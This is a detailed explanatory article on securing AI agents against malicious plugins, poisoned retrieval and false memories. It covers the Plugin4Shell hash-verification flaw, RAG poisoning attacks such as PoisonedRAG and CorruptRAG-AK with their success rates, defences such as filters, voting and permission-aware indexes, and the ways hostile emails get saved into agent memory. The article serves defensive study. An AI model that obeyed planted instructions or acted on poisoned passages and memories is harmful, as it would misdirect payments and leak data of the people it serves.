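The flaw concerned plugins, which are packages that can contain skills and connections to outside tools. A plugin registry lists where the agent can fetch each plugin, often a Git repository. Git is a version-control system that identifies each saved version of a project, called a commit, by a 40-character hash. The registry pins a plugin by listing the hash of the reviewed commit.

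The agents asked for the right commit but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make that request return different files, and the agent would install them while reporting the pinned version to the user. This could happen even if the reviewer had approved a harmless plugin and the registry listed the correct hash. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation described pinned Copilot plugins as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

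AIR classifies the flaw as zero-click remote code execution, which means an attacker's code can run on the user's machine without any action by the user. The code then has the same access as the agent, which is often everything the user can reach. The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, whether as a dishonest author, through a stolen account or by taking over an abandoned project. This makes an attack harder, but a pin is supposed to help in exactly these situations.

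Registries could not repair the flaw because they supplied a correct hash, and the failure happened later, when the agent on the user's machine turned that hash into a set of files. AIR notes that a registry could block the variant used against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot by accepting plugins only from hosting services that prevent it, which in practice means GitHub. That would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not stop the variant that affects Gemini CLI. Because GitHub prevents the first variant, users of those three agents were at less risk if all their plugins came from there, so AIR's headline of "millions of agents affected" describes broad exposure rather than known victims.

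The repair itself is small. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes it as one line of code that identifies the version actually on disk and stops the installation if it differs from the pin. Anthropic and OpenAI have added such a check. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Version with the fix | Position on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
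| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's public list of changes mentions the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No sign of a fix in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the tool for most users and told AIR it will not patch it |

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Three months later, Copilot's users were still waiting for a fix. Until Microsoft ships one, they can limit who may add plugin sources and accept only plugins hosted on GitHub. In June, Google moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to its successor, Antigravity CLI. Anyone still running Gemini CLI should assume that its pins can fail.

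The fixes were also poorly publicized. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes but omit this one, so an administrator relying on them would have had no reason to update quickly. As of 18 September, none of the vendors had issued an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to find and track vulnerabilities.

Even after a correct check at installation, skill files can change on the user's machine. Another program might edit SKILL.md, or the skill might rewrite itself. Daniel Vaughan cites an experiment by Ning and colleagues in which skills that altered their own content for later harm succeeded 69.3% of the time. Vaughan says Codex 0.147.0 doesn't rehash skill files between sessions, and he recommends doing so at the start of each session. The stored hashes must be somewhere the agent can't write, or a malicious skill could update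 them too.

### What the standards require

A shared standard is an obvious place to prevent an omission that four companies made. Representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a standard for plugins, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026, six weeks before AIR's disclosure. It defines a common folder layout and a short manifest so that the same plugin works in different clients. Codex, Copilot, Cursor and VS Code were among the products that supported it at launch, according to Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins*.

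The specification does not require hashes, signatures or permissions. Its manifest allows ten fields, of which only the schema identifier and the plugin's name are compulsory. The others include a description, a licence and a version number. Clients must report any other top-level field and then ignore it, so a list of permissions added there would have no effect in a client that follows the standard. A client can define security fields in its own extension area, but other clients ignore them.

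Kirschner (2026), writing for the steering committee in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, explains that this was deliberate. Version 1.0 covers only the structure that clients need to find and load a plugin's parts. Each client remains responsible for installation, updates, permissions, sandboxing, publisher identity and signatures. A small standard is easier to adopt, and products with very different permission systems might never have agreed on a larger one. But plugins now move between clients more easily than any guarantees about them do. The standard could require a client that offers pinning to verify the files it receives, without setting rules for permissions or signatures. A shared test of that requirement would have exposed Plugin4Shell in any client that ran the test.

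OWASP's proposals are much more demanding, though nothing obliges a client to follow them.

| | Agent Plugins 1.0 | OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* | OWASP's risk list, version 0.5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No field | A manifest should include one | Pin skills and their libraries to hashes |
| Signature | No field | A manifest should include one for production use | Refuse unsigned skills and updates |
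| Permissions | No field | A manifest should list them and deny network access by default | Refuse skills that declare none, and enforce the limits at run time |
| Updates | Clients may compare version numbers | A manifest should state the version | Businesses should have a person approve each one |

The proposed format also has a field for the result of the skill's latest security scan, which the publisher would fill in. OWASP's own risk list warns that publishers can understate a skill's permissions and assign it a falsely low risk level, and a scan result in the same file deserves no more trust. A client would need to get the result directly from the scanner or check the scanner's signature. The two organisations also have some ties to the companies selling a remedy. Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer and one of the three researchers behind Plugin4Shell, helps lead OWASP's skills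 project.

### Permissions and sandboxes

A permission manifest lists the files, network addresses and tools that a skill is supposed to need, which helps a reviewer spot requests unrelated to the task. The manifest restricts the skill only if the runtime enforces it. Otherwise, the skill's script can contact an outside server even when the manifest lists no network addresses.

One way to confine a skill is to run it in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can read, change or contact. These limits apply whether or not the model recognises an attack, which matters because agents seldom do. OWASP's sample sandbox runs a skill's script in a container and stops it after 30 seconds. The container has no network connection, so the script could not send stolen passwords to an attacker. It would not protect a user who followed a fake set-up instruction by hand and ran the download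 outside the container.

Isolation is often optional. According to OWASP, OpenClaw runs its tools directly on the user's computer by default, and most users never set up the container it offers. Microsoft's security team warned in February 2026 that OpenClaw was unsuitable to run on an ordinary personal or work computer.

Running a skill's scripts in a container does not restrict its prose instructions, and most skills contain only prose. A malicious instruction in SKILL.md works by getting the agent to use its own tools, such as its mail account or its connection to the payment system. The limits therefore have to cover everything the agent does while the skill is in its context. Vaughan reports that Codex 0.147.0 applies its sandbox to a whole session, so trusted and untrusted plugins in that session have the same permissions. He recommends running them in separate sessions.

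Finer control is difficult to achieve for prose. If several skills are in the context, the runtime sees the action that the model proposes but can't tell which skill's text led to it. If the skills have permission sets *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ, the cautious rule is to allow only what all of them permit:

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ.

Under this rule, the assistant could not send mail while the invoice skill and a spreadsheet formatter were both loaded, because the formatter doesn't need to send any. The rule is safe, but it would soon make a session with many skills useless, which is another reason to separate skills by task.

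Even a perfectly enforced sandbox has to leave the skill enough access to do its work. The invoice skill needs to read invoices and purchase orders, write to suppliers and prepare payments. With only that access, a malicious version could send price lists to a competitor through the company's mail service, overlook an inflated invoice, or put the wrong account number on a payment. It could do all this without touching a file outside the permitted folders or contacting a forbidden server.

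Restricting the network to approved sites has the same limitation, since an attacker may be able to receive data through one of them. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* summarises research from the 2026 Black Hat security conference in which Claude Code leaked data through an allowed domain and Gemini CLI ran code before its sandbox had started. The attacks used public GitHub content, not skills, to influence agents in automated software builds, and the researchers knew of no widespread exploitation. But a skill with access to the same domain could attempt the same leak.

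Narrower credentials can reduce the remaining risk. OWASP gives the example of an injected instruction that causes a skill meant to read a database to delete records. If the skill's database account is read-only, the database will reject the deletion whatever the model proposes. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guidance for plugin developers also recommends least privilege and using the client's confirmation prompts for destructive actions. A prompt is useful when it shows what the action will do. Before releasing a supplier's payment, for example, the employee should see the amount and account number that the payment system will use, since the malicious skill may have influenced the assistant's summary.

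### Updates and removal

A pinned skill keeps any flaws that its publisher has since fixed. OWASP illustrates the danger with OpenClaw itself. At one count, 12,812 installations were open to remote takeover because users had not applied available fixes. Those flaws were in the agent, but an outdated skill can expose users in the same way. Automatic updates would deliver fixes sooner, but they would also deliver a malicious release immediately, as with the skills that Zenity found, and OpenClaw can load a changed skill without restarting.

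OWASP recommends that businesses verify the signature on every update and have a person approve it. The reviewer should compare the old and new versions of every file, including the reference files, and look for new links or permissions. Even one altered sentence can make a skill dangerous. If an update fixes a serious flaw, the company can disable the skill until someone has reviewed the new version, rather than skip the review to install it sooner.

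When a registry removes a malicious skill, installed copies usually keep working. Vercel and Microsoft took down the skills in the Zenity case, but users still had to delete their own copies, as TechRadar reported. A company can delete its copies quickly only if it has a record of the version, hash and location of each skill it runs.

Deleting or replacing the skill folder may not be enough. Under Agent Plugins 1.0, each plugin can have a data directory for files such as installed libraries and generated code. Clients must keep this directory when the plugin is updated, and they may choose whether to delete it when the user uninstalls the plugin. A program that a malicious version left there could therefore remain after an update to a clean version, and the clean version's hash would still match. Investigators also have to clear that directory, then look for anything the skill wrote to the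 agent's memory.

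## Retrieved documents: planting, filtering and permissions

An attacker who can't edit the payment policy may still be able to place a contradicting text alongside it in the purchasing assistant's context. Whether that changes the assistant's answer depends on how the search ranks passages and how the model handles contradictions between them.

### How a search selects passages

The runtime prepares the collection before anyone asks a question. It splits each document into passages, because a whole contract would fill too much of the context when only one paragraph matters. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) used a standard test collection of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, each roughly 100 words long. Splitting can cause errors. If one passage gives the €10,000 limit and the next gives the exceptions, a search may return the limit alone.

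A model called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that works like a position in space. The encoder is trained to place texts about similar things close together. The runtime stores each embedding in an index with its passage.

When an employee asks who must approve a payment, the encoder turns the question into an embedding too. The search compares it with those in the index, often by cosine similarity:

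cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖).

The result is 1 when the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *p* point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. The search ranks the passages by this score, and the runtime gives the model the question and the top *k* passages. In published tests, *k* is usually between 5 and 10. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each candidate passage together and then reorders the list.

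None of these steps checks whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so a supplier's letter about payment approval can score as high as the company's own policy.

A planted passage succeeds only if it ranks among the top *k* search results and then changes the model's answer.

### PoisonedRAG and its famous result

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) built the first attack of this type around those two conditions. It planted five texts for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. The attack needed no access to the encoder. The paper, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), also tested several defences and found them insufficient.

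The small proportion of planted texts, five among 2.7 million, offers little protection because the search keeps only the top few results. A planted text therefore competes only with the handful of genuine passages closest to the question.

The 97% figure overstates what an attacker with one document could do. Korn points out that when the attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves five, the planted texts can fill the whole context. The model then has no genuine passage to compare them with, so the test shows only that it repeats what it is given.

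### What newer benchmarks find

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini and found a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. Their benchmark covers 13 attacks and 7 defences. It also tests the attacks on collections with added genuine texts that correctly answer the target questions. The table shows how often four of the attacks succeeded.

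| Attack | Original collection | Some correct texts added | Many correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the encoder | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instructions | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, which discredits the sources of the right answer | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Planted text that makes the system refuse to answer | 85% | 3% | 2% |

In the original collection, retrieval returned only one correct text for most questions, which left room for planted ones. Adding correct texts filled that room and gave the model more evidence for the right answer. Retrieving more passages (a larger *k*) did not by itself protect the model. In the original collection, a larger *k* mostly brought in irrelevant material, and most attacks remained highly effective. In the enlarged collections, it brought in more planted texts, but most attacks became no more successful because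 the model also received plenty of correct texts. CorruptRAG-AK was an exception, working better as *k* grew when some correct texts had been added to Natural Questions.

Company documents are often more like the original collection than the enlarged ones. A company's payment approval limit may appear in only one paragraph of one policy, whereas Wikipedia may describe a famous event in dozens of articles.

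Zhang and colleagues also compared ten language models, all from 2025 or earlier. Planted instructions worked least often on Claude, succeeding 65% of the time, compared with 94% on GPT-4o-mini. The gap was much smaller for CorruptRAG-AK, which succeeded 79% of the time on Claude and 88% on GPT-4o-mini. This is probably because a model can learn to ignore commands in a document, but a false statement looks like the information it was asked to find.

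How often a planted passage succeeds depends heavily on the design of the system around the model. Korn ran CorruptRAG-AK against four designs, all using GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions. Each question had only one planted passage, so genuine evidence was normally present too. Among questions that each system had answered correctly before the attack, the standard design, which searches once and answers, gave the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time. The rate was 43.8% for an agent that could search again and open individual documents, and 24.4% for a recursive design, in which the model writes code to examine a large body of text piece by piece.

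Without an attack, these three systems were all about 92% accurate, so the differences aren't due to general ability. But the recursive design received about 2,600 passages, while the standard one received ten. The recursive design's advantage may come from better reasoning, the larger amount of genuine text, or both, and the experiment can't show which. In the fourth design, a separate copy of the model examined each passage, and the copies then debated. The attack succeeded 45.5% of the time against this design, but even without an attack, the system gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions. Korn warns that the original version of that design may work better than this reimplementation.

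The purchasing assistant is most like the agent that can search again. An attack success rate of 43.8% is much better than 81.9%, but still far too high for an assistant that prepares payments. Korn also compared the attack with a plain passage stating the same wrong answer. In three of the four designs, most of the attack's advantage over the plain passage came from its persuasive framing once retrieved, and less from ranking higher, so a better search engine alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

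### Filtering by content

A filter removes suspicious retrieved passages before the model receives them. Some filters use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, because early attacks produced garbled strings. Others look for passages that resemble one another too closely or contradict the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%. TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and then has the model check them against what it learned in training, reduced it to 5%.

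How well filtering works depends largely on what the filter has learned to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that many test sets contain surface cues left over from the way researchers generated the planted texts. When they removed one such cue from PoisonedRAG's passages, searches still returned 93% of them, but the share missed by a content filter called RAGuard rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Removing a different cue from a medical test set raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage from zero to 82.7%.

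TrustRAG's second stage might catch some of those, since it draws on what the model learned in training. That helps with well-known facts, but training doesn't teach a model the purchasing department's approval limit, so the model has nothing to compare a false limit with.

Filters also remove genuine passages. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the filter would actually use. They measured those rates themselves on four collections:

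| Filter | What it looks for | Genuine passages removed | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Unusual wording | 0.3% | 503 ms |
| Duplicate check | Identical or nearly identical passages | 3.9% | 0.4 ms |
| RAGDefender | Tight groups of similar passages | 5.7% | 19 ms |
| RAGuard | Uneven wording within a passage, unusual similarity to the question | 9.8% | 487 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of similar passages | 24.4% | 125 ms |
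| Contradiction check | Passages that conflict with the others | 42.0% | 7,258 ms |

The times are for an ordinary desktop processor, so a company with better hardware would wait less. The loss of genuine passages is harder to fix. If only one passage contains the approval limit, a filter that removes 24.4% of genuine passages has roughly a one-in-four chance of removing it, and the assistant must then answer without the policy.

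The usual summary score, the AUROC, can hide such failures. It is the chance that a filter rates a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Kumar and Sahaym's own filter kept an AUROC of 0.953 after they removed a cue, yet at its chosen threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted passages. It still tended to rate planted passages as more suspicious than genuine ones, but nearly all of them now scored below the threshold. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would have reduced the misses to 32.1%, but a company would have to know that it needed moving. An attacker who knew the filter's design got 97.7% of planted documents past it, and Kumar and Sahaym don't recommend it as a defence.

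A newer approach looks at a model's internal activity instead of the text alone. In *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a reranker's activations, the numbers the reranker computes internally while comparing a question with a passage. The detector recognised more than 85% of poisoned contexts with very few false alarms, then replaced the suspicious passages. Attack success fell by an average of 88.74% on three question sets. The results cover only one poisoning attack. The activations may capture something deeper than wording, or they may reflect the same cues that misled the text filters. Testing the detector with those cues removed would help to tell which.

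Some systems retrieve from a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relationships between them that software extracts from the documents. A planted document can add a false relationship, such as one that wrongly lists a company as a supplier's owner. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a defence that breaks a complex question into steps, looks for inconsistencies at each step, and removes the compromised links. The defence recovered much of the accuracy lost in the attack.

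### Checking sources at ingestion

A company can also check a document when it enters the collection. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists hashes, digital signatures, document metadata and forgery detection among the available methods. It suggests scoring sources by signals such as citation counts and institutional affiliation. Much of this list comes from vendors, and RAND gives no measurements of how well the methods work against planting.

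These methods check different things, and only some resist an attacker. Anyone can type "Finance Department" into a file's author field. Kumar and Sahaym therefore assume the attacker controls every field in a document that describes it, and they take the source from the system that received the document. The purchasing assistant could do the same by recording whether a file came from the finance department's restricted folder or the supplier mailbox. That record would remain correct even if the file was falsely labelled as company policy.

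Trust scores need similar care. Citation counts may be informative for medical papers, but internal policies have none. If the runtime only shows the score to the model, a persuasive passage may lead the model to ignore it. If the runtime searches only the finance folder for approval rules, no supplier's letter can enter the results, so that search doesn't need a trust score.

A source check can't detect a false document from an approved source. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) considers an insider who changes a figure and signs the altered document with a valid key. The document passes the signature check, as does a malicious skill signed by its own publisher.

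### Letting passages vote

Aggregation limits the influence of bad passages that reach the model. Suppose the search returns ten passages, the model answers the question from each one separately, and the most common answer wins. If all ten agree, an attacker can replace four without changing the result, because the vote is still six to four. Replacing five produces a tie. If the passages split seven to three, replacing one of the seven makes the vote six to four, and replacing a second produces a tie.

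In the worst case, each replacement takes a vote from the leading answer and gives one to its rival. With *w* votes for the leader and *r* for the runner-up, the answer survives *m* replacements if

*w* − *m* > *r* + *m*, or *m* < (*w* − *r*)/2.

An attacker who can only add passages has less control, because new passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, whichever answer those support. In the seven-to-three case, two planted passages supporting the minority answer would leave the vote at seven to three if they displaced two minority passages, but would produce a tie if they displaced two majority passages.

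*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach to retrieval and called it RobustRAG. Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where "€10,000" and "ten thousand euros" would count as different answers. RobustRAG's keyword method extracts the important words from each separate answer and counts each word once per answer, so a bad passage that repeats a false name many times adds only one to that name's count. The model then writes a final answer using only the words that appear in enough answers, without seeing the passages.

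RobustRAG can also combine the answers as the model writes them. At each step, the model computes next-token probabilities from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. If no token leads by a large enough margin, RobustRAG uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents. A passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so one bad passage has a bounded effect here too.

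These limits make it possible to prove that no planted passage could produce a wrong answer to a particular question. With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of questions with short free-text answers. The guarantee holds however the planted passage is worded or ranked, even if the attacker knows the method. The remaining questions have no guarantee, although the system may still answer them correctly.

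In actual attacks, RobustRAG kept attack success rates at or below 15%, compared with as high as 97% for an undefended system on question answering. Accuracy without an attack usually changed little, but answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The mathematics carries over to current systems, but the percentages may not, because the tests used small models that are now old and 100 questions per question-answering set.

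The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. It no longer holds when five of ten passages are planted, and it can fail with far fewer. If only one genuine passage states the approval limit, a single planted passage giving a false limit can tie the vote. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where PoisonedRAG's texts seem to have taken nearly all five places, RobustRAG reduced the attack's success rate only from 62% to 31%.

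### PRA-RAG and a weaker guarantee

RobustRAG is slow because the model must answer from many passages separately. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the vote to embeddings instead, so the model answers only once. It retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It turns each group into a vector and finds the smallest ball that is centred on one of these vectors and contains more than half of them. The model then receives a weighted average of the central group's embeddings. For closed models, which don't accept embeddings, another model first turns this average back into text.

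The method depends on groups without any planted passage being the majority. For *K* retrieved passages, *m* of them planted, and groups of size *n*, the condition is

C(*K* − *m*, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, so the condition holds. With two, only 20 are clean and the guarantee fails. The main tests planted just one, although the paper describes this as a poisoning rate of 20%.

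With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, PRA-RAG reduced the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, PRA-RAG's accuracy under attack was 37%, lower than RobustRAG's 56%. Averaging three passages may lose details that such questions need.

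These results are better than the proof guarantees. It limits how far planted text can move the averaged embedding, but does not establish whether the answer is correct. The average limit for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions was between 1.21 and 1.43 radians, depending on the attack. A right angle is 1.57 radians, and vectors at a right angle have a cosine similarity of zero, so the proof allows a very large change in meaning. The low attack success is an experimental result, which a new attack could overturn.

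The method also assumes some separation between groups of clean and planted passages. The main text says this separation needn't be strict, but an appendix calls it necessary for choosing a clean group. Without it, no method based only on the geometry of embeddings can identify the clean group. An attacker can nearly remove this separation by changing a single figure in an otherwise genuine passage.

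### When only a number changes

Patil found that changing a figure in a passage barely changes its embedding. When a tax deduction was raised from $22,500 to $72,500, the embeddings of the old and new versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Across 174 altered passages and two encoders, larger changes in value didn't produce larger changes in the embedding. Detectors with thresholds of 0.05 or more caught none of the altered passages.

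Many encoders produce a passage's embedding by averaging the vectors of its *n* tokens. If changing a number moves the vectors of its *t* tokens by at most *B* each, the average moves by at most *tB*/*n*. A three-token number has little weight in a 200-token passage, so changing 22,500 to 72,500 may barely move the embedding. This argument ignores the fact that in modern encoders, changing one token also alters the vectors of the tokens around it, so it doesn't cover all encoders that work by averaging, as Patil claims. The measurements do support the conclusion for the two encoders tested.

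This weakens several of the defences above. Search ranks the false version as highly as the true one, a filter that groups similar passages puts the two together, and voting helps only if other retrieved passages give the correct figure.

RAGShield uses fixed patterns to extract sums of money and percentages from a passage. It works out what each value refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single person, and compares it with the value other sources give for the same item. If the values disagree, it blocks the passage or replaces it with one that gives the accepted value. The check adds about 8 milliseconds per question.

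In a test on 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority, RAGShield caught all 430 altered values, while a check based on embeddings missed 81.6% of them. But every attack changed a value that appeared in at least two passages, and only 86 of the 199 distinct items in the collection did, so the result doesn't cover the rest. A altered approval limit that appears in only one company policy would be among the harder changes to catch.

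The pattern matching is the other weak point. In a separate test, 43 of 139 attempts got through because the software failed to recognise numbers written as words, sums abbreviated with a "K", or amounts given as a percentage of another figure. When it did extract a value, the comparison always caught the change. Patil suggests that unusual formats are also harder for the answering model to use, which may limit the damage, but a stronger model could probably process "fifteen thousand" easily.

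False alarms remain largely unmeasured. RAGShield raised none on 100 ordinary Wikipedia passages, but those contained no government figures for it to check. A fairer test would use genuine documents whose figures differ for legitimate reasons, such as covering different tax years or setting separate limits for two regions. A purchasing department would see such differences constantly.

The company can avoid this problem for a few critical values by not searching for them. The payment system can instead take the approval limit from a setting that only finance can change, and the supplier's account number from the supplier register. The assistant can still use the policy document to explain the rule, but an altered copy would no longer change which payments go through.

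### Carrying permissions into the index

An index copies documents but doesn't automatically keep their access rules. Suppose a company indexes its salary files along with its policies. The assistant's account needs access to all of them to build the index. If the assistant also uses that account to search, any employee can get answers based on the salary files.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program like this, which has more authority than the person it serves and uses that authority on the person's behalf. *ConfusedPilot*, a 2024 paper by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, applied the idea to Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365. The researchers showed that text in a company document could corrupt the answers Copilot gave to employees, and that confidential data could leak through Copilot's retrieval cache. Patil cites the work as an example of the insider threat, because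 someone with ordinary rights to create documents can cause the problem.

To prevent such leaks, the runtime has to attach each document's permissions to every passage taken from it, and search with the permissions of the employee who asked. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists AC-RAG, which enforces detailed authorisation for retrieved knowledge, as a defence of this kind.

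If the search ranks all documents before removing forbidden ones, eight of the top ten might be salary files the employee isn't allowed to read. The answer would then be based on the remaining two, even if a useful policy ranked fourteenth. Filtering first avoids this because the search ranks only passages the employee may read and returns the best ten. However, it can make the index slower or more complicated, particularly when permissions differ for every document.

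Telling the model not to reveal a forbidden passage is much weaker than either option, because the passage is already in the context and the instruction only marks it as forbidden.

Permissions also change, so when an employee moves from finance to sales, the index should stop returning finance documents to them immediately, without waiting for the next weekly update. The runtime can recheck permissions in the original system just before it passes a document to the model, though this adds a short delay. Only people who may read every document used in a summary or cached answer should be able to read it.

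A supplier that runs assistants for several companies must also keep each customer's documents apart. It can give each customer, or tenant, a separate index, which makes a programming error less likely to expose another company's files. A shared index is cheaper to run but relies on a correct tenant filter in every search. The runtime should identify the tenant from the employee's login and never from the model's search request, because text in the context can influence that request.

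### Limiting who may add documents

Read permissions do little against planting, because the attacker wants as many people as possible to retrieve the planted document. Protection depends on controlling who can write to the collection. Korn's attacker might edit a wiki page, upload a file to a shared folder or compromise an outside source that feeds the index, and each of these routes needs its own limit.

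In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, advised people to put glue on pizza. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable content on the web pages the feature used. Nearly anyone can publish on the web, and the search returned bad advice that was already there, so nobody had to attack Google's systems or plan a deception.

A company can decide what enters its own index, whereas a search engine can't restrict who writes on the web. The company could let only finance staff publish payment rules, require a second person to approve changes, and put supplier correspondence in a separate collection. The assistant would search that collection for letters and invoices but not for rules. The drawback is that other employees could no longer correct mistakes they found in a policy, so someone in finance would have to respond quickly when they reported one.

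Xiang and colleagues also mention a case in which poor access control in retrieval made it possible to hijack Microsoft Copilot. As in *ConfusedPilot*, the rules for reading and writing had to work together, because a person with few rights can contribute text that an assistant with more rights then acts on for someone else.

### Removing stale and duplicate documents

An outdated document can do the same harm as a planted one. Korn's tests included a plain passage that contradicted the correct answer, partly to represent old or mistaken company documents. When the search returned this passage, the standard design gave the passage's wrong answer 49.3% of the time, and the agent that could search again gave it 14.9% of the time. These figures cover only questions the systems had answered correctly without the passage, so the correct information was normally available.

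If the company lowers its approval limit to €5,000, it should take the €10,000 policy out of ordinary searches. Auditors may still need the old version, so the company can keep it in an archive that the assistant searches only when someone asks about an earlier date. Each policy needs an owner, an effective date, and a record of what it replaces. Without that information, the search has no basis for ranking the new version first, because both versions match the question about equally well.

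RAGShield includes two checks of this sort. It flags documents that refer to an outdated tax year, and it flags changes that fall outside the government's usual schedule, such as a new tax threshold in June. Company policies seldom follow a regular calendar, but the finance department could supply the dates of its approved changes.

Duplicates cause a different problem, because voting treats each copy as separate evidence. Suppose seven old emails have the previous policy attached and three newer documents give the current limit. If all ten are retrieved, the old limit wins seven to three, and by the rule above the result even looks safe against one planted passage. An aggregation method should count all copies of a file as one source.

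Matching hashes identify exact copies, but near-copies are harder to find, and Patil's result shows why removing them automatically based on embedding similarity is risky. The policy with a €5,000 limit and the one with a €10,000 limit may differ by only that number, so a program that deletes near-duplicates could discard the current version and keep the old one. The program should compare dates and extracted values before it deletes anything.

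Removing too much can also leave a collection vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues found that extra correct texts made attacks far less successful, so a collection with exactly one passage on each subject would be easier to attack. Repetition is useful when it comes from separately maintained sources, such as the finance policy and the payment system's own documentation. When the limit changes, both need an update, and if they disagree, the company can see that one has been missed.

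When someone deletes a document, the runtime must also delete its passages from the index and clear any cached answers based on it. Otherwise the assistant may keep using the deleted text. A log of the passages used for each answer would let the company find the payments a bad document influenced and any notes the agent saved from it.

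## How false memories are written and recalled

The purchasing assistant writes its own notes, so a supplier's email can affect what goes into them. A false note does harm only if the assistant saves it, the runtime loads it in a later session, and the model acts on it. Some studies count an attack as successful when the note is saved and others when the model acts on it, which is one reason their success rates range from almost zero to more than 99%.

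### Facts, experiences and procedures

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides persistent memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the workplace, such as the furniture supplier's account number. Experience memory records past tasks and how they turned out. For example, the assistant might save how it settled a mismatch between an invoice and a delivery note, and do the same next time. Procedural memory holds steps that the agent follows whenever a particular kind of task comes up, much as it would follow a skill.

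A false fact puts a wrong value into an otherwise normal payment. A false experience supplies a precedent, and the model has little reason to doubt a method recorded as successful in its own memory. The agent carries out the steps of a false procedure on every matching task, so Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the most damaging of the three types to corrupt.

### How an agent comes to save something

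The simplest way to get an entry into an agent's memory is to instruct the agent to remember it. The instruction should come from the user, but a model that receives everything as one sequence may also follow an instruction in a web page or email. It then saves what the text specifies without checking whether the information is worth saving.

Agents also save information that nobody asked them to save, because many system prompts contain a standing policy to keep whatever seems useful. OpenClaw's policy, in the version that Dash and colleagues examined, was to save relevant or important information, with no precise limits. An email about a supplier's new payment terms would qualify even if it were false and contained no instructions.

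The third route is compaction, in which the runtime has the model condense the history into notes when the context fills up or a session ends. The prompts for this step usually don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, so a claim from a supplier's letter can end up beside the employee's own statements, with nothing to show where each came from. Models also tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so a repeated claim is more likely to be kept in the notes. The fourth route in the paper, which only some agents have, turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

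In most systems, nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to save it and the store itself.

### Loaded every time or searched on demand

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw leaves its memory in the store until the agent calls a search tool.

An agent that loads its whole memory every session applies a user's preferences without having to look for them, but it also loads any false entry, even in unrelated sessions. Such a memory has to stay small. Hermes starts condensing its own at 2,200 characters, roughly a page, which a careful user could read through. A memory that the agent searches can grow much larger. A false entry there has no effect until a search returns it, but it may go unnoticed among thousands of others.

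### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, that separately measures whether a false memory is written and whether it later influences the agent. It has 3,240 attack cases in six classes and seven kinds of work, including email, calendars, web browsing and running code. Each case gives the agent an ordinary task involving a document, message or tool result that contains hostile text. After the session, a language model judge checks whether the memory now holds the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the agent receives a related request in a new session, and the judge checks whether the false entry affected the response.

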